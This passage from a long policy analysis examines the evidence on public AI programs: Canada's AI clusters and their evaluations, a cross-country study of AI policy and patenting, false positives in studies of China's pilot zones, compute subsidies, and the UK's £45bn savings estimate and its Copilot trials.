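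EY made a narrower comparison with firms in the industries that each cluster serves. Scale AI's smaller partners increased their revenue by 20 percent in 2020–21, while their industries grew by 7 percent. Employment rose by 7 percent at the partners and 1 percent in their industries. Comparing firms within an industry removes some of the bias, but it does not distinguish firms that were already expanding from firms that expanded because they joined the cluster.

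Canadian programs provide direct evidence that this matters. Through the Accelerated Growth Service, federal advisers help promising smaller firms find government support. Statistics Canada's *Assessing the economic impact of Accelerated Growth Service program participants* (Hamit-Haggar, 2024) compared the service's clients with firms of similar size in the same industries. Before receiving any advice, the firms that joined in 2017 already had almost twice the revenue growth and twice the employment growth of the other firms.

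If the same is true of the clusters, most of the 36 points could disappear. Suppose researchers found other firms that had grown as fast as the cluster partners before the partners joined, and 38 percent of those firms were high-growth afterwards. The estimated effect would then be about 5 points.

### Asking the people who got the money

The clusters also received C$125 million from the second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a C$443.8 million program that runs from 2021 to 2031. The program also funds research chairs, the three national AI institutes and computing. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) assessed this second phase using surveys, interviews, case studies and program data.

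In a survey of cluster funding recipients, 38 percent of respondents said they would not have gone ahead with their projects without the funding. Most progress reports omit this direct question about the counterfactual. But only 34 of the 61 recipients responded, so the 38 percent represents about a dozen of them. The true share would be about 20 percent if none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, and about 67 percent if all of them would have.

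Recipients may also want more funding later, which gives them a reason to call the money essential. Some of their other answers are hard to interpret. For example, 88 percent said the cluster provided funding that was not available elsewhere, but most recipients would have gone ahead in some form without it.

The other 62 percent said they would have done less, hired fewer people or started later, so they are not all deadweight. The average delay would have been 1.7 years. If a project brings in C$1 million a year, starting it 1.7 years earlier is worth about C$1.7 million in total, whereas a project that would otherwise never have happened is worth C$1 million for every year it runs.

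The funded projects were expected to create 562 jobs by 2025–26, but the survey found an average increase of only 3.6 full-time positions per project. Across 45 projects, that comes to 162 jobs, or 29 percent of the expected number. If those jobs were spread evenly across the projects, about 60 were at projects that would not have existed without the funding, and even some of those 60 workers may have left similar jobs elsewhere.

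ISED plausibly attributes the shortfall to delays. By 2023–24 the clusters had paid out about C$21 million of the C$48 million in their funding agreements for the strategy, and Scale AI had paid out C$2.1 million of C$5.2 million. The 162 jobs are an interim count from a small survey, so the projects could still meet their target. Even so, the shortfall shows why an evaluator should not report expected jobs as if people already held them.

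The date on the evaluation is probably wrong. It is labelled January 2025, but it covers the period up to 31 March 2025 and includes results for the whole 2024–25 fiscal year. It is also not among the four evaluations that ISED (2025) lists as led by the department that year. January 2026 seems more likely. The date affects how to interpret the jobs figure, because the projects' deadline was more than a year away in January 2025 but only about two months away in January 2026.

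The evaluators name two limitations. Many projects were still at an early stage, so there was little data on their results. Firms could also draw on many other federal AI programs, which made it hard to isolate the effect of this one. To address this, the evaluators asked people involved in the strategy about its specific impact. However, nearly all of the 38 people they interviewed had a stake in its success. They were department managers, executives and board members of the funded organisations, holders of AI chairs and members of the strategy's committees.

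ISED was more candid about this problem in its 2022 evaluation of the superclusters, which used 71 interviews and five case studies, also without a comparison group. The department warned that the findings might be too positive because some interviewees ran the program or received money from it. The later evaluation relies on much the same kind of evidence but does not include that warning among its limitations.

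### Using tax records to find a comparison group

Canada already has the records for a better test. In the Accelerated Growth Service study, Hamit-Haggar found 98 percent of the clients on the government's list in Statistics Canada's business register. Hamit-Haggar could then link these clients to tax, payroll, research and export data from before and after they received advice. No firm had to fill in a survey, and the same records covered firms that the service had never helped.

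Hamit-Haggar then matched each client to one non-client with similar earlier growth and applied difference-in-differences to the pairs. There were 108 matched pairs for 2017, 153 for 2018 and 119 for 2019. The table gives the clients' advantage in growth after three years, in percentage points:

| Year clients joined | Revenue | Employment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | +5.8 | +11.8 | +8.2 |
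| 2018 | +5.3 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| 2019 | +2.0 | −2.5 | −5.4 |

Hamit-Haggar concludes that the service had considerable effects, which is generous given the last row. The pandemic may explain part of the decline, if it hit clients harder than other firms. Matching also left a gap in earlier research spending of 0.129 standard deviations for the 2017 group, slightly above the paper's limit of 0.1. As with any matching, clients and matched firms may also have differed in ways that were not recorded. Still, the study could have produced results unfavorable to the program, and the results for one year were partly unfavorable.

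Linked records do not help if researchers leave out unsupported firms. Statistics Canada's *Impact assessment of business innovation and growth support programs on firm performance* used a database that covered 123 federal programs in 2020. It found that funding had small positive effects on revenue and employment and a negative effect on profit. But the study included only firms funded in every year from 2015 to 2020, which also excluded any that closed during that period. It could show whether a firm did better in years after it got more money, but not how the firm would have done with none.

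A study of the clusters could start with the program's 1,805 small and medium-sized partners as of December 2025. Researchers would record when each firm joined its first project, then match it to firms in the same industry and province with similar size, age and recent growth. They could compare the two groups' revenue, employment and output per worker over time, with separate results for each joining year and cluster. For Scale AI, they would also need to distinguish companies that sell AI from those that use it, because a successful project might lead sellers to hire more staff and users to need fewer.

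The database of federal programs would help with the problem that the AI strategy's evaluators could not solve. It shows how much other federal support each firm received, so researchers could match cluster partners with firms outside the cluster that had received similar support from other federal programs. The comparison would measure what the cluster added to that support.

Comparing firms also suits this program better than comparing regions. Policy researchers David Wolfe and Travis Southin argue that the five clusters are really industry-led research consortia with members far beyond their home regions (reported in Lowey, 2026, *Federal government ignored successful cluster characteristics in creating innovation “superclusters” program*). If so, comparing Montréal with other cities would miss many of Scale AI's partners, and some of those partners would be in the comparison cities.

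Lowey also reports that the clusters have not significantly improved Canada's innovation performance, citing an expert panel's review of the country as a whole. Like the government's success figures, this criticism doesn't account for what would have happened without the clusters. National performance might have been worse, and a program of this size could help its members a good deal without noticeably changing a national average.

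The best comparison group would probably be firms that applied for cluster projects and were narrowly rejected, like the one used for Britain's Smart grants. The clusters choose projects through competitive calls, so they should be able to identify these firms, but they would need to keep and share the applications and scores. Their existing records have gaps. ISED's auditors sampled 29 project reports and found that some were incomplete or had little information on how the project served the program's goals. According to the same audit, the department already had agreements with Statistics Canada to supply economic data on cluster members and project participants.

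## What do the comparison-based studies of AI programs show?

Unlike the Canadian evaluations, several studies compare countries, cities or firms that had an AI program with others that did not. These studies do not yet show that AI programs deliver the promised benefits. The study with the widest coverage found that inventors' output of AI patents grew more slowly after their government adopted an AI policy than it did elsewhere, while a slightly larger share of their patents was novel. The study's own checks do not establish whether the policies caused either change. Studies of Chinese cities report much more positive results, but their methods make such results easy to get.

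### Inventors in 42 countries

Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, used about 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019. They took government policies from an OECD database, asked ChatGPT ten times whether each one was a national policy about AI, and kept those with at least seven yes answers.

The study counts a country as having an AI policy from the year of its first one. For the United States this is the National Robotics Initiative of 2011, and for Britain it is the founding of the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, in 2015. But Canada's first policy in the data is a directive on automated decisions in government, dated a year before the strategy that funded its AI institutes, and Norway's is a law on testing self-driving vehicles. The study therefore measures what happens after a government adopts any of several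 kinds of AI policy, not just after it spends money.

The method is a *stacked* difference-in-differences, which avoids using early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. For each adopting country, the researchers put together its inventors and those in countries that had no policy yet or never adopted one. They followed both groups from five years before the policy to as many as eight years after it, then combined all these datasets in one regression:

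E(Y) = exp(βP + inventor effect + year effect)

Y is an outcome such as the number of AI patents an inventor filed that year, and P equals 1 once the inventor's country has a policy. Each dataset has its own inventor and year effects. The estimated change is e^β − 1, so the β of −0.095 for patents means a 9.1 percent fall.

| Outcome | Change relative to countries without a policy |
|---|---|
| AI patents per inventor | −9.1% |
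| AI patents weighted by citations | −37.6% |
| Citations per AI patent | −29.9% |
| Novel AI patents per inventor | +3.5% |
| Share of AI patents that are novel | +2.8 percentage points |

A patent counts as novel here if no other application filed that year has closely similar text. About 26 percent of an average inventor's AI patents meet this definition. The falls are relative to the comparison countries. Inventors in countries with a policy filed more patents than before, but their output grew more slowly. The two citation estimates are imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level.

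The data appear to include only years in which an inventor filed at least one AI patent, which could make a useful policy look harmful. If a grant lets someone file one patent in a year when they would otherwise have filed none, the country gains a patent, but the average per active inventor may fall. National totals would include that extra patent, however, and they fell by 23 percent relative to countries without a policy.

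### Could the fall be an investment?

Liu and colleagues interpret the fall as the start of a *J-curve*, in which output drops while inventors attempt harder problems and later rises above its old path. Their model shows how a grant could have this effect. An inventor chooses between a safe project worth w and a risky one that costs c and earns V with probability p. If the government pays a grant G for risky projects, the inventor takes the risk when

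pV − c + G ≥ w, or p ≥ (w + c − G) ÷ V

If w is 10, c is 20 and V is 100, only inventors with at least a 30 percent chance of success take the risk without a grant. A grant of 10 lowers that threshold to 20 percent. If inventors' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent, the number of risky projects per 100 inventors rises from 40 to 60. The number of risky projects that succeed rises from 16 to 21, but total patents fall from 76 to 61 because safe projects always lead to a patent in the model.

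The grant led to 5 more risky successes but 20 fewer safe patents, so it is worthwhile only if each success is worth more than four safe patents. Two-thirds of the grants are also deadweight, because 40 of the 60 recipients would have chosen risky projects anyway.

In this model, a fall in citation-weighted patents is a concern, unlike a fall in the number of patents, because it means the additional breakthroughs were not good enough to make up for the safe patents inventors gave up. One can still defend the policies by arguing that citations understate the value of breakthroughs or that the breakthroughs come later.

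The measured shift towards novelty is also much too small to explain the fall. Even if the additional 2.8 percent of patents that were novel had received no citations, average citations would have dropped by about 3 percent instead of 30. In fact, novel patents receive more citations than others on average. They are 0.8 percentage points more likely to receive none, but almost twice as likely to be in the most-cited 0.1 percent. They also take about 13 percent longer to develop, by a rough measure, but that delay in another 2.8 percent of patents would reduce output by less than half a percent.

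Liu and colleagues point out that many exploratory projects fail before anyone files a patent. This could explain some of the missing patents, but it is harder to see why it would make the filed patents so much less cited.

A J-curve also requires a recovery. Over a follow-up of up to eight years, output began to recover about three years after the policy. By the eighth year, countries with the policy had significantly more patents in the top 1 percent by citations than the comparison countries, but still had fewer patents in total.

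Very few countries contribute to that result. The data end in 2019, so only countries with a policy by 2011 can have an eighth year. The United States is the only such country among the 25 whose starting dates the study lists. Another 22 started in 2015 or later, which leaves at most four years of follow-up. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, took off around 2012 with American companies among the leaders, so American inventors might well have produced more breakthroughs by 2019 even without the robotics initiative.

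The separate estimates for these countries give the J-curve some support. Patents tended to fall more where novelty rose more (correlation −0.41). Japan fits the pattern best: its novel share rose 6.5 percentage points and its patents fell 18 percent. But the novel share rose in only 11 of the 25 countries. In nine, including Britain, Germany, France and Canada, the estimates for both novelty and patents were negative, so inventors there do not seem to have traded quantity for originality. China had 13 percent more patents and no significant change in novelty.

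### Did the policies cause the fall?

If AI policies caused the change, it should be concentrated in AI. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis for all other patents. They describe the effects there as much smaller, but their estimates are about the same size:

| | AI patents | Other patents |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per inventor | −9.1% | −9.2% |
| Patents weighted by citations | −37.6% | −33.3% |
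| Citations per patent | −29.9% | −36.4% |

None of the estimates for other patents is statistically significant, but that is because their margins of error are wide. Subtracting the change in other patents from the change in AI patents, as in the triple difference used for Bavaria's cluster policy, gives an effect on the number of AI patents of roughly zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker AI research may have held back other fields. This may have happened to some extent, but an AI policy is unlikely to reduce patents for engines and medicines as much as patents for AI. It seems more likely that patenting in general grew more slowly in the countries that adopted policies early.

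Other checks also weaken the result. With Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, the fall in the number of patents disappears and the fall in citation-weighted patents shrinks to about 16 percent, although this check used less than a quarter of the data. Controlling for GDP per person reduces the fall to 6 percent for the number of patents and 18 percent for citation-weighted patents.

The rapid growth of Chinese patenting is unlikely to be the full explanation. China was a comparison country until 2016, but the number of patents still fell by 9 percent when the researchers left out both China and the United States. They also assigned policies to random years, and only about 3 percent of these simulations produced a comparable fall. The difference between the two groups of countries is therefore probably real, though something other than AI policy may have caused it.

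Some inventors may also have kept more of their work secret. To test this, Liu and colleagues looked at military AI patents, where secrecy matters most, and found no significant change. But their military category includes wireless communication and ordinary data processing, and it covers more than a third of the observations in the main analysis. This makes it a poor test of military secrecy and an even weaker test of whether companies keep commercial methods secret.

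### Two conclusions from the same estimates

*Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports the same estimates for patents and citations but interprets them differently. It calls the fall counterintuitive and attributes it partly to governments' failure to pick the best projects. The later version calls the policies "effective in incentivizing scientists to pursue more risky" inventions and treats the fall as a temporary side effect of that success.

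In the earlier version, the fall also gets deeper over time. Inventors filed 3 percent fewer patents than the comparison group in the year of the policy, 8 percent fewer a year later, 12 percent fewer after two years and 15 percent fewer from the third year on. This shows that the typical country in the data had not recovered by 2019. It is consistent with the later recovery, because most of the observations behind the last figure are from the third and fourth years.

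Both versions examine American patents that acknowledge government funding. In the earlier version, Liu and colleagues found that funded patents were 6 percentage points more likely than unfunded ones to be in the top 10 percent by citations before the robotics initiative, but only 1 point more likely afterwards. They took this decline as a sign of worse selection. In the later version, funded patents are 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel but only half as likely to be in the top 1 percent. This time they argue that a government should fund projects that often fall short, because private investors would probably have paid for projects that always succeeded.

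That argument is correct within its limits, but if success suggests that the money was unnecessary and failure suggests admirable risk-taking, no citation count can show that the government chose badly. Comparing funded projects with similar ones that narrowly missed funding, as Howell's study of energy grants does, avoids this problem. The patent comparison only compares funded inventions with unfunded ones in the same technical field.

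Researchers often reinterpret their results as a paper develops, and the later version adds evidence on novelty and recovery. But a minister could quote one version to claim that AI policy works and an opponent could quote the other to claim that it fails, although the estimates that the two versions share support neither claim.

### Grants, infrastructure and rules

Liu and colleagues also estimated results for different kinds of policy:

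| Kind of policy | AI patents per inventor | Novel share, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and other financial support | −8.9% | +2.4 |
| Computing, training and networks | −14.2% | +3.6 |
| Guidance and regulation | −8.1% | −2.3 |
| Strategy and oversight | −1.9%, not significant | +0.4, not significant |

They suggest that guidance and regulation may restrict inventors' freedom to explore, and they link this to American moves to deregulate AI. The lower novel share is consistent with that idea. But if the 8.1 percent fall is evidence that rules harm innovation, the same kind of evidence implies that grants harm it slightly more. Governments also tend to adopt several kinds of policy together, and European countries adopted most of the regulatory policies, so the estimates may reflect other differences between Europe and the rest of the world.

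Policies aimed at firms with fewer than ten employees were associated with 10 percent more patents and 13 percent more citation-weighted patents. This agrees with the evidence that research grants work best for small firms, but the support is weak because the outcome covers all of a country's AI inventors, most of whom presumably worked elsewhere.

### China's AI pilot zones

China began naming cities as AI pilot zones in 2019. Many studies have since compared these cities with others, usually by difference-in-differences, and almost all report benefits. This agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be because the studies share the same weaknesses.

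The government chose cities that were already strong in AI. When national demand for AI grows, a city with good universities and hundreds of AI firms will probably gain more than a city with neither, whether or not it becomes a pilot zone and even if the two grew at the same rate before 2019.

The zones also overlapped with other programs. China adopted a three-year AI plan in 2016 and a larger national plan in 2017, followed by a series of related policies. A nationwide policy does not distort the comparison if it affects all cities equally. But if most of the money went to the leading AI cities, a study that compares those cities with others will count the effects of the earlier plans as effects of the pilot zones.

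Many of the outcomes are hard to interpret as benefits. Patent counts, a common choice, can be misleading. In the 42-country data, Chinese inventors averaged 1.64 AI patents in years when they filed any, and American inventors averaged 1.48. But only 18 percent of an average Chinese inventor's AI patents were novel, compared with 34 percent for an average American inventor. A city can also raise its count by paying firms to apply for patents.

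Other studies use a composite index, which combines several statistics into a single score for something like the "quality" of a city's development. The researcher chooses the statistics and their weights. If the index includes public spending on technology, a program can raise the score just by spending money. And if a study finds that the zones raised an index by 0.03, nobody can compare that gain with what the zones cost.

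### One event, dozens of outcomes

The number of studies is itself a problem. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes that the zones did not affect, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

Suppose researchers test 100 outcomes, the zones affect only 5 of them, and the researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting each real effect. They will find about 4 real effects and 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 false ones, so more than half of the significant results will be wrong. *Natural Experiments*, part of an online guide to data analysis, cites simulations in which the false share also exceeded 50 percent when researchers tested many more outcomes than there were real effects.

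Those simulations are from *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023), which also re-examined two events that finance researchers have used repeatedly. The events were a set of American state laws on company takeovers and a US Securities and Exchange Commission experiment that lifted restrictions on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Many published results were no longer statistically significant once Heath and colleagues allowed for the number of outcomes researchers had tested.

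The short-selling experiment is a useful comparison because it was much better designed than the pilot zones. From 2005 to 2007, the regulator lifted the restrictions for a randomly chosen third of about 3,000 companies. According to *The Road to False Positives* (2024), early studies found no effect on the amount of short selling, share returns or volatility, yet more than 80 later studies reported indirect effects on the companies. Without a direct effect on short selling or share prices, the indirect effects had no obvious cause, so many of them are probably false. Studies of the pilot zones are at least as open to false findings, because the government picked the cities instead of drawing them at random.

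The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 50 outcomes, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, so an estimate must be about 3.3 times its standard error instead of 2. This is strict, especially when outcomes are related, and will miss some real effects. The count must also include tests by all the researchers who used the event, even those who found nothing and never published.

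With the same correction, each of the five main estimates in the 42-country study would need to be at least about 2.6 times its standard error to be statistically significant. The fall in the number of patents is borderline, and the other four results, including the rise in novelty, do not meet this threshold.

Chance alone does not explain why nearly all the pilot-zone studies are favourable, since chance findings should be unfavourable about half the time. Either the zones had wide-ranging benefits, or the chosen cities would have done better anyway, or researchers and journals left disappointing results unpublished. More studies of the same cities cannot separate these explanations well, because any advantage those cities had will affect every study.

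### Contracts that come with data

The evidence is more convincing on the narrower question of whether access to Chinese government data helps AI companies develop commercial software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial-recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. Agencies with many surveillance cameras could give contractors large amounts of video to train their software on, while others had little to offer. Companies developed substantially more software for commercial customers after winning a data-rich contract than after winning a data-poor one.

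Access to data probably explains the difference, because a company can reuse software trained on the police video in products for shops or banks. The money and prestige of a contract cannot easily explain it, since both groups won government contracts. The study does not show that AI programs work overall. It counts software products without measuring their value, and the data came from surveillance of the public, so any loss of privacy or freedom for the people on camera is a negative spillover.

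### Who gains from a subsidy for computing?

When a government subsidises computing time, part of the money may go to the companies that sell it. In the standard economic model of a competitive market,

buyers' share of the subsidy = S ÷ (S + D)

S is the percentage by which supply rises when the price sellers receive rises by 1 percent, and D is the percentage by which demand falls when the price buyers pay rises by 1 percent. Suppose an hour on an AI chip costs $2, the government pays 50 cents of it, and D is 1.5. If S is 0.5, because data centres are full and new ones take years to build, buyers get a quarter of the subsidy. The market price rises to about $2.38 and buyers pay about $1.88, saving about 12.5 cents. If S is 6, because providers can easily add chips, buyers get 80 percent of the subsidy and save 40 cents.

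The size of the program relative to the market therefore matters. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund is too small to affect the world price of computing, so if recipients can buy from any provider, they should keep nearly all of the benefit. If they must buy from a few domestic data centres with little spare capacity, the owners of those data centres could capture much of it.

Displacement depends on the same conditions. If the number of available chips is fixed, a subsidy moves chips from unsubsidised firms to subsidised ones without increasing the total amount of computing. This helps the country only if the subsidised firms make better use of the chips. A comparison of the two groups would therefore overstate the benefit.

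The same applies to vouchers for AI software. If firms can spend a voucher only with a few approved suppliers, those suppliers have a reason to raise prices. Evaluators can check for this by recording what subsidised and unsubsidised customers pay for the same product before and after the program starts. They should also check whether prices rose for everyone, since a general increase would not show up as a difference between the two groups.

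## Do AI tools bought for government save the time and money claimed?

A government that buys AI for its own staff can check its own offices and accounts for the benefits. In three British trials, officials with an AI assistant reported saving time every day. None of the trials reliably measured the time saved or showed that a department spent less as a result. The British government nevertheless estimates that digital technology could save £45 billion a year.

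### Where the £45 billion came from

The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that full digitisation could bring "over £45 billion per year" in savings and productivity benefits, or 4 to 7 percent of public sector spending. This estimate covers only the public sector, unlike the £400 billion that ministers quote for the whole economy. A minister later gave Parliament three components, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025): £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

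The automation estimate began in 2023, when the Central Digital and Data Office, then the government's digital strategy unit, classified almost a third of civil service tasks as routine and concluded that AI could automate them. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) notes that the unit did not examine whether this was feasible or what it would cost. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, the government then scaled up the unit's findings on central government, the health service and the police to cover the whole public sector. The government gave a range of £36 billion to £72 billion, treated the lower figure as cautious, and set no date for achieving either.

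Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She said some savings would come easily, but in other cases it might take a year and a half of investment to save 1 percent.

Nobody outside government knows how much of the £45 billion would be *cashable*, meaning that a department could cut its budget or spend the money on something else. The minister said that "a sizable proportion" would be. When a member of the House of Lords asked for a breakdown, the government declined, saying the estimate was meant to show "the value at stake" (Parallel Parliament). The Treasury also left the figure out of its 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets. Asked why, a minister called it a long-term estimate and pointed to a separate target of at least 5 percent savings and efficiencies in every department by 2028–29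 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

A newer estimate, for the civil service alone, does separate lower costs from staff time. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, published in February 2026, puts the potential benefit of AI at £6.3 billion a year, of which £1.1 billion (about 17 percent) would be lower costs and £5.2 billion is the value of staff time. The estimate is still based on job descriptions instead of measurements of work. According to Global Government Forum's *UK outlines methods to quantify benefits of digital investment in government* (2026), a language model read 200,000 job descriptions and scored over 1.5 million tasks for how far current AI tools could do them or help with them.

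### Why a committee called it hype

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital government, citing the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as its example. The MPs argued that such projections damage the government's credibility, confuse and demoralise civil servants, and lead them to expect that over-optimism will be rewarded. They also found no clear plan for turning the government's digital vision into results.

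Estimating the most that a technology could save is reasonable, but presenting that maximum as savings to expect is a problem, as when the technology secretary Peter Kyle called it "a £45bn jackpot". DSIT's review put the benefit at "over" £45 billion, but five months later a minister told Parliament it was "up to" £45 billion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025).

In its October 2026 reply to the committee, the government admitted that it cannot publish annual figures for what departments and public bodies spend on digital transformation, because its financial systems do not allow it. It promised only to consider improvements "over time", according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It did agree to develop a strategy to reduce its dependence on a few large suppliers. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee,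 objected that ministers were asking taxpayers to fund technology without being able to show where the money went.

The government estimates that the public sector spends about £26 billion a year on digital technology. But without annual figures for each public body, Parliament cannot check whether the savings a department reports from new software exceed what it spent on it.

### Three trials of one assistant

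Most of the British evidence on actual use concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches a user's files. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest trial. Two participating departments published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

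| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September–December 2024 | October–December 2024 | October 2024–March 2025 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main evidence | Survey of 7,115 users | One-week diaries from 300 users | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Comparison group | None | 11 non-users, for interviews and test tasks | Non-users, not chosen at random |
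| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | Time saved on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day |

The 26-minute figure came from a multiple-choice question. Users picked a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers, so the figure's precision comes from the arithmetic. In a letter, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, called the figure "curiously specific" and asked how officials had calculated it.

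At the Department for Business and Trade, users recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators sensibly counted the time spent as a loss if someone did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was available. This correction cut the average saving on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss. It may go slightly too far, since a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted can still be useful.

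The time savings in this evaluation were close to the 26 minutes, although news reports contrasted the two. Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of tasks in the diaries gives about two hours a week per respondent, or roughly 25 minutes a working day. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the saved time raised productivity, but they said that measuring this was not a key aim and that they had collected little data on it, so the question remains open.

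### Why reported minutes can mislead

People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it. In the cross-government trial, only 2 percent of respondents had never used Copilot, but usage records show that about 20 percent of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the people who did not respond saved nothing, the average saving for all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes instead of 26. If everyone had responded, the average reported saving would probably have been somewhere in between.

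Users must also guess how long the work would have taken without the tool, which is a counterfactual that nobody observed. The Department for Business and Trade checked these guesses by watching staff do the same tasks with and without Copilot:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
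| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Summaries were much faster and better. Slides were faster but far less accurate, so someone would have had to spend time correcting them. Users reported in their diaries that they saved 12 minutes per email, but in the test they saved 13 seconds. The evaluators describe the two results as similar, but the reported saving is longer than the whole test task. Only 11 people took part in the test, so differences in skill could explain the result for any single task.

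According to usage records, licence holders in that department averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, the average user would have to save about 22 minutes per action to save 25 minutes a day. That is plausible for writing up a long meeting but not for an email.

The Department for Work and Pensions improved on both designs by also surveying staff who didn't use Copilot and by setting its analysis plan before collecting data. It asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks. Users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users, and the gap grew to 19 minutes after adjusting for differences between the groups. Almost all of the increase came from adjusting for interest in AI. The evaluators argue that, without Copilot, AI enthusiasts would spend longer than others on tasks such as searching for information, so a simple comparison hides part of the saving.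 That could be right, but staff reported their initial interest only after months of using Copilot, and a good experience may have changed how they remembered that interest.

A bigger problem is that the 19 minutes appears to be the average saving *per task*, because the estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and average 19. Someone who did all eight every day would save over two and a half hours, yet only 30 percent of users reported saving more than one hour. The survey answers therefore cannot be an accurate record of minutes, and the 19 minutes is not comparable with the 26 minutes from the larger trial.

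The reported saving of 26 minutes, if accurate, is about 6 percent of a working day. The £45 billion estimate assumes that AI could cut the relevant spending by 31 percent. The trials lend little support to that assumption, though they do not refute it, because an office assistant is only one form of automation. They also conflict with what the estimate implies about who would benefit. According to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, DSIT believed that junior staff did far more routine work than senior staff. In the cross-government trial, however, several middle and senior grades reported above-average savings.

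All three trials tested Copilot as it was in late 2024 or early 2025, and none of the evaluations names the language models behind it. Newer models are much more capable, so these results are a poor guide to what an assistant could save today.

### From minutes to money

Clifton-Brown also asked how saved time would benefit the public sector, and whether the benefit would exceed the cost of licences, training and maintenance. The trials only partly answer these questions. In the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 percent of the users who answered a question about their saved time said they had spent some of it on other work. In the Department for Business and Trade, some interviewees mentioned using the time for strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. That department had planned a cost–benefit analysis (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the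 evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*), and its value-for-money work was still under way in September 2025 (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*).

Estimated savings can shrink considerably after accounting for how many staff use a tool and how long they spend checking and correcting its output. Suppose a department buys 1,000 licences for staff who cost £25 an hour and work 220 days a year. If each person saved 26 minutes a day, the total would be about 95,000 hours a year, worth £2.4 million. But if only 800 people use the tool, and each saves 12 minutes a day after checking and corrections, the total is 35,200 hours, worth £880,000 and equal to the work of about 22 full-time employees.

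The saving is spread across 800 people, at 12 minutes each, so managers cannot simply do without 22 of them. The example assumes that managers rearrange the work and leave four posts unfilled, that staff spend half of the remaining saved time on something useful, and that each person needs two hours of training. It prices the licence at £18.10 a month, the top of the range that Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* gives for commercial customers.

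| | Effect on the budget | Effect including staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Four unfilled posts | +£162,800 | +£162,800 |
| Other useful work | 0 | +£358,600 |
| Licences | −£217,200 | −£217,200 |
| Training time | 0 | −£50,000 |
| Total | −£54,400 | +£254,200 |

The tool is worth buying, but it leaves the budget worse off. A minister who had promised £2.4 million in savings would have to find another £54,400.

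At this price, the break-even point for a Copilot licence is less than two and a half useful minutes saved per day by the average holder. At double the price, it is less than five. Copilot may well save that much time even if users greatly exaggerate their savings. But to recover the cost of the licences in cash, the department would have to cut six posts.

Saved time is worth its full salary cost only if it leads to something the public values. If a decision letter waits three weeks for approval, drafting it 12 minutes faster does not help the person waiting. A tool can also create work for others, for example by making it easy to write long documents that colleagues have to read. Cashable savings are more likely when AI takes over a whole service. The Government Digital Service's framework suggests counting productivity gains as job reductions only "in extreme cases", such as a chatbot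 that allows a call centre to close.

### Testing a tool that keeps changing

Microsoft added features to Copilot during the cross-government trial, including agents (assistants tailored to an organisation's own data). Because software changes like this, an evaluation can be out of date before it is published. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, a 2025 companion to the Treasury's *Magenta Book*, recommends planning for such changes from the start, with quick tests during the early rollout and regular evaluations afterwards. It also notes that software makes experiments easier, because an administrator can control exactly who gets access and when.

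One of its suggestions is to randomise the timing of access. Suppose a department divides its staff at random into three groups, which get the tool in January, April and July, and the supplier releases a better version in April. Evaluators compare each group with colleagues who are still waiting:

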